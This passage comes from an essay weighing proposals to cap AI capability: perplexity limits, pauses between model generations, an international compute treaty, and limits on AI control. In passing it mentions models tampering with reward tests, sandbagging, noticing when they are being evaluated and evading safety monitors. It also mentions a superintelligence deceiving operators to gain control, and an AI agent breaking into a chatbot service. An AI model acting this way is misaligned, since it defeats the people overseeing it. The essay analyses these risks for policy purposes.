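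It leaves out much of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many capability tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures:

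| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

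Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat, as the news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagine a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any word containing the letter Z, so a single such word in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but catching subtler ones might require reading the company's training code and data. Some cases may not be tricks, since a company could have good technical reasons to train a model for something other than predicting the next token.

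Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Its models with larger pretraining also score better on an automated measure of misalignment, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan cautions that this trend is harder to interpret because more capable models are also better at noticing when they are being tested.

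These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI didn't propose one. Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan also wants several measures. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he would track capability after all training, whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check the numbers. Auditors would be needed whichever measure had priority, because a company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests.

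Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do some good even in its current form, but they see two ways it could fail. One is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one of them into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then probably build more intelligent AIs without breaking the limit.

Progress could also build up while the limit is in force, because companies would go on discovering better training methods that they couldn't fully use. Suppose the methods become three times as efficient each year and the limit lasts two years. When it ends or somebody breaks it, the same computers can do what would once have taken nine times as many. Even a cap that had held perfectly could then end in a hard takeoff. Larsen and colleagues would reduce this danger by lifting the limit gradually and also restricting research on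 training methods. They add that the stored-up progress does net harm only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good, which depends on how people use the time.

### Binding every developer

A team can cap its own AGI without anyone's permission, but a cap on all AGIs has to bind people who don't want one. So far, the limits in force are voluntary. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one.

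Outsiders have to take the companies' word for this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. This would set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement, limiting the speed of progress but not the level of intelligence reached. It would also give people time to examine each model before it helped to make another.

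An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and he puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If they always want a larger lead, they will never decide it is time to slow down.

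The American lead may be more secure than it looks, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy, so ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and keep its lead. That is a good argument for a pause of some months, but it doesn't help much with a lasting cap, since a rival 14 months behind that never stops will eventually exceed the cap.

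A lasting cap therefore needs an international agreement. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². They chose to limit computing because inspectors can count chips, whereas they can't directly measure intelligence. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. People could keep using existing AI systems.

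Better training methods would gradually make a limit on computing ineffective. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. The draft's limit is a hundredth of that figure. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run just under the limit would match a run of 10²⁶ after a little more than four years. Scher and colleagues expected this problem, and their agreement would also ban research that makes training advanced AI more efficient. But that ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people may be able to devise a better algorithm without the building and power supply that a data centre needs. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence services, which would bring the scheme a little closer to the worldwide surveillance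 of Goertzel's AI nanny.

The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. Recent statements from China support this. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes first, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. He would limit only systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals. He therefore rejects a general slowdown, but his limit is close to the 2007 idea of a machine that can't rewrite itself. The two governments agreed in September to notify each other of AI incidents, but they haven't defined an incident yet.

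### Limiting control instead

Luuk, whose simulation found that slow experiments and compulsory approvals hold back even a superintelligence, argues that governments should worry less about intelligence and more about what AI systems know and control. He scores an agent's intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and represents its power to affect the world as

IKC + KC + C

The last term covers someone with enough control to do great harm without knowing or understanding much. The middle term covers agents that follow existing recipes. An AI that scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for control has a total of 0.35. Doubling its intelligence raises the total to 0.40, while doubling its control raises it to 0.70.

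Luuk would therefore give AI systems as little access as their work requires, keep dangerous knowledge away from them, and have several people approve any critical action. Some approvals should be physical. For example, an AI at a waterworks might recommend a change to the chemical dosing, but an engineer would have to turn a key to make the change. These measures would also work against unintelligent systems that a cap on intelligence would not restrict, such as the selling program in the crash of 2010.

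He also argues that limiting intelligence is either impossible or unnecessary. In a fast takeoff, no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system improved itself. In a slow one, there would be time for restrictions on control and knowledge to work instead. But he overlooks limits that people set in advance. OpenAI's proposal would stop a company from training the next model, so nobody would have to make a running one less intelligent. If restrictions on control have time to work in a slow takeoff, so do limits on intelligence. In Luuk's own simulation, less intelligent researchers took longer in every scenario.

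The formula has a similar weakness. It makes control look decisive partly because every term contains C, and it treats C as something people can hold fixed while I rises. But a more intelligent machine may be better at gaining control, by deceiving its operators or finding flaws in their software. Luuk answers that well-designed institutions divide authority, so deceiving one employee isn't enough. To get past such defences quickly, a machine would have to find a flaw, have the means to exploit it, and act before anyone responded.

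The best reply to Luuk is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. He accepts that if this is true, restricting control is futile and only the machine's own values can keep people safe. He denies that it follows from superintelligence, and he is right that it depends on the particular system. But the evidence from present systems is not reassuring. The Greek publication InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), mentions an AI agent that got into a public chatbot service during a training exercise. Luuk concedes that his approach is weakest where everything happens on computers and there is no physical gate.

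The confinement methods that Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed work only on less advanced systems, and the same is probably true of Luuk's restrictions. Governments therefore have reason to want a limit on intelligence as well.

### A ceiling that rises

Bugaj and Goertzel's cap kept an AGI near human level, while OpenAI's limits would allow AI to go well beyond it. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that these limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable. This is much closer to a controlled ascent, in which engineers raise the limit in stages. The main difference is that a whole industry would have to raise its limits together.

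The proposal also avoids most of the ethical objection of 2007. A company that obeys OpenAI's limit simply doesn't train a more capable model, so it isn't holding back an existing mind that could resent the limit.

A rising limit could turn into a permanent cap if the safeguards never became good enough. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle, since they say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. It could also happen in practice. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with what it could do for pretraining. Companies that had spent billions on computers would then have better methods that the limit kept them from using, which would give them a strong incentive to decide that their monitoring was adequate.

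An outside party would have to judge whether a system had reached the limit. Pachocki's plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia notes in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Bugaj and Goertzel's proposal for a temporary cap left out the same details.
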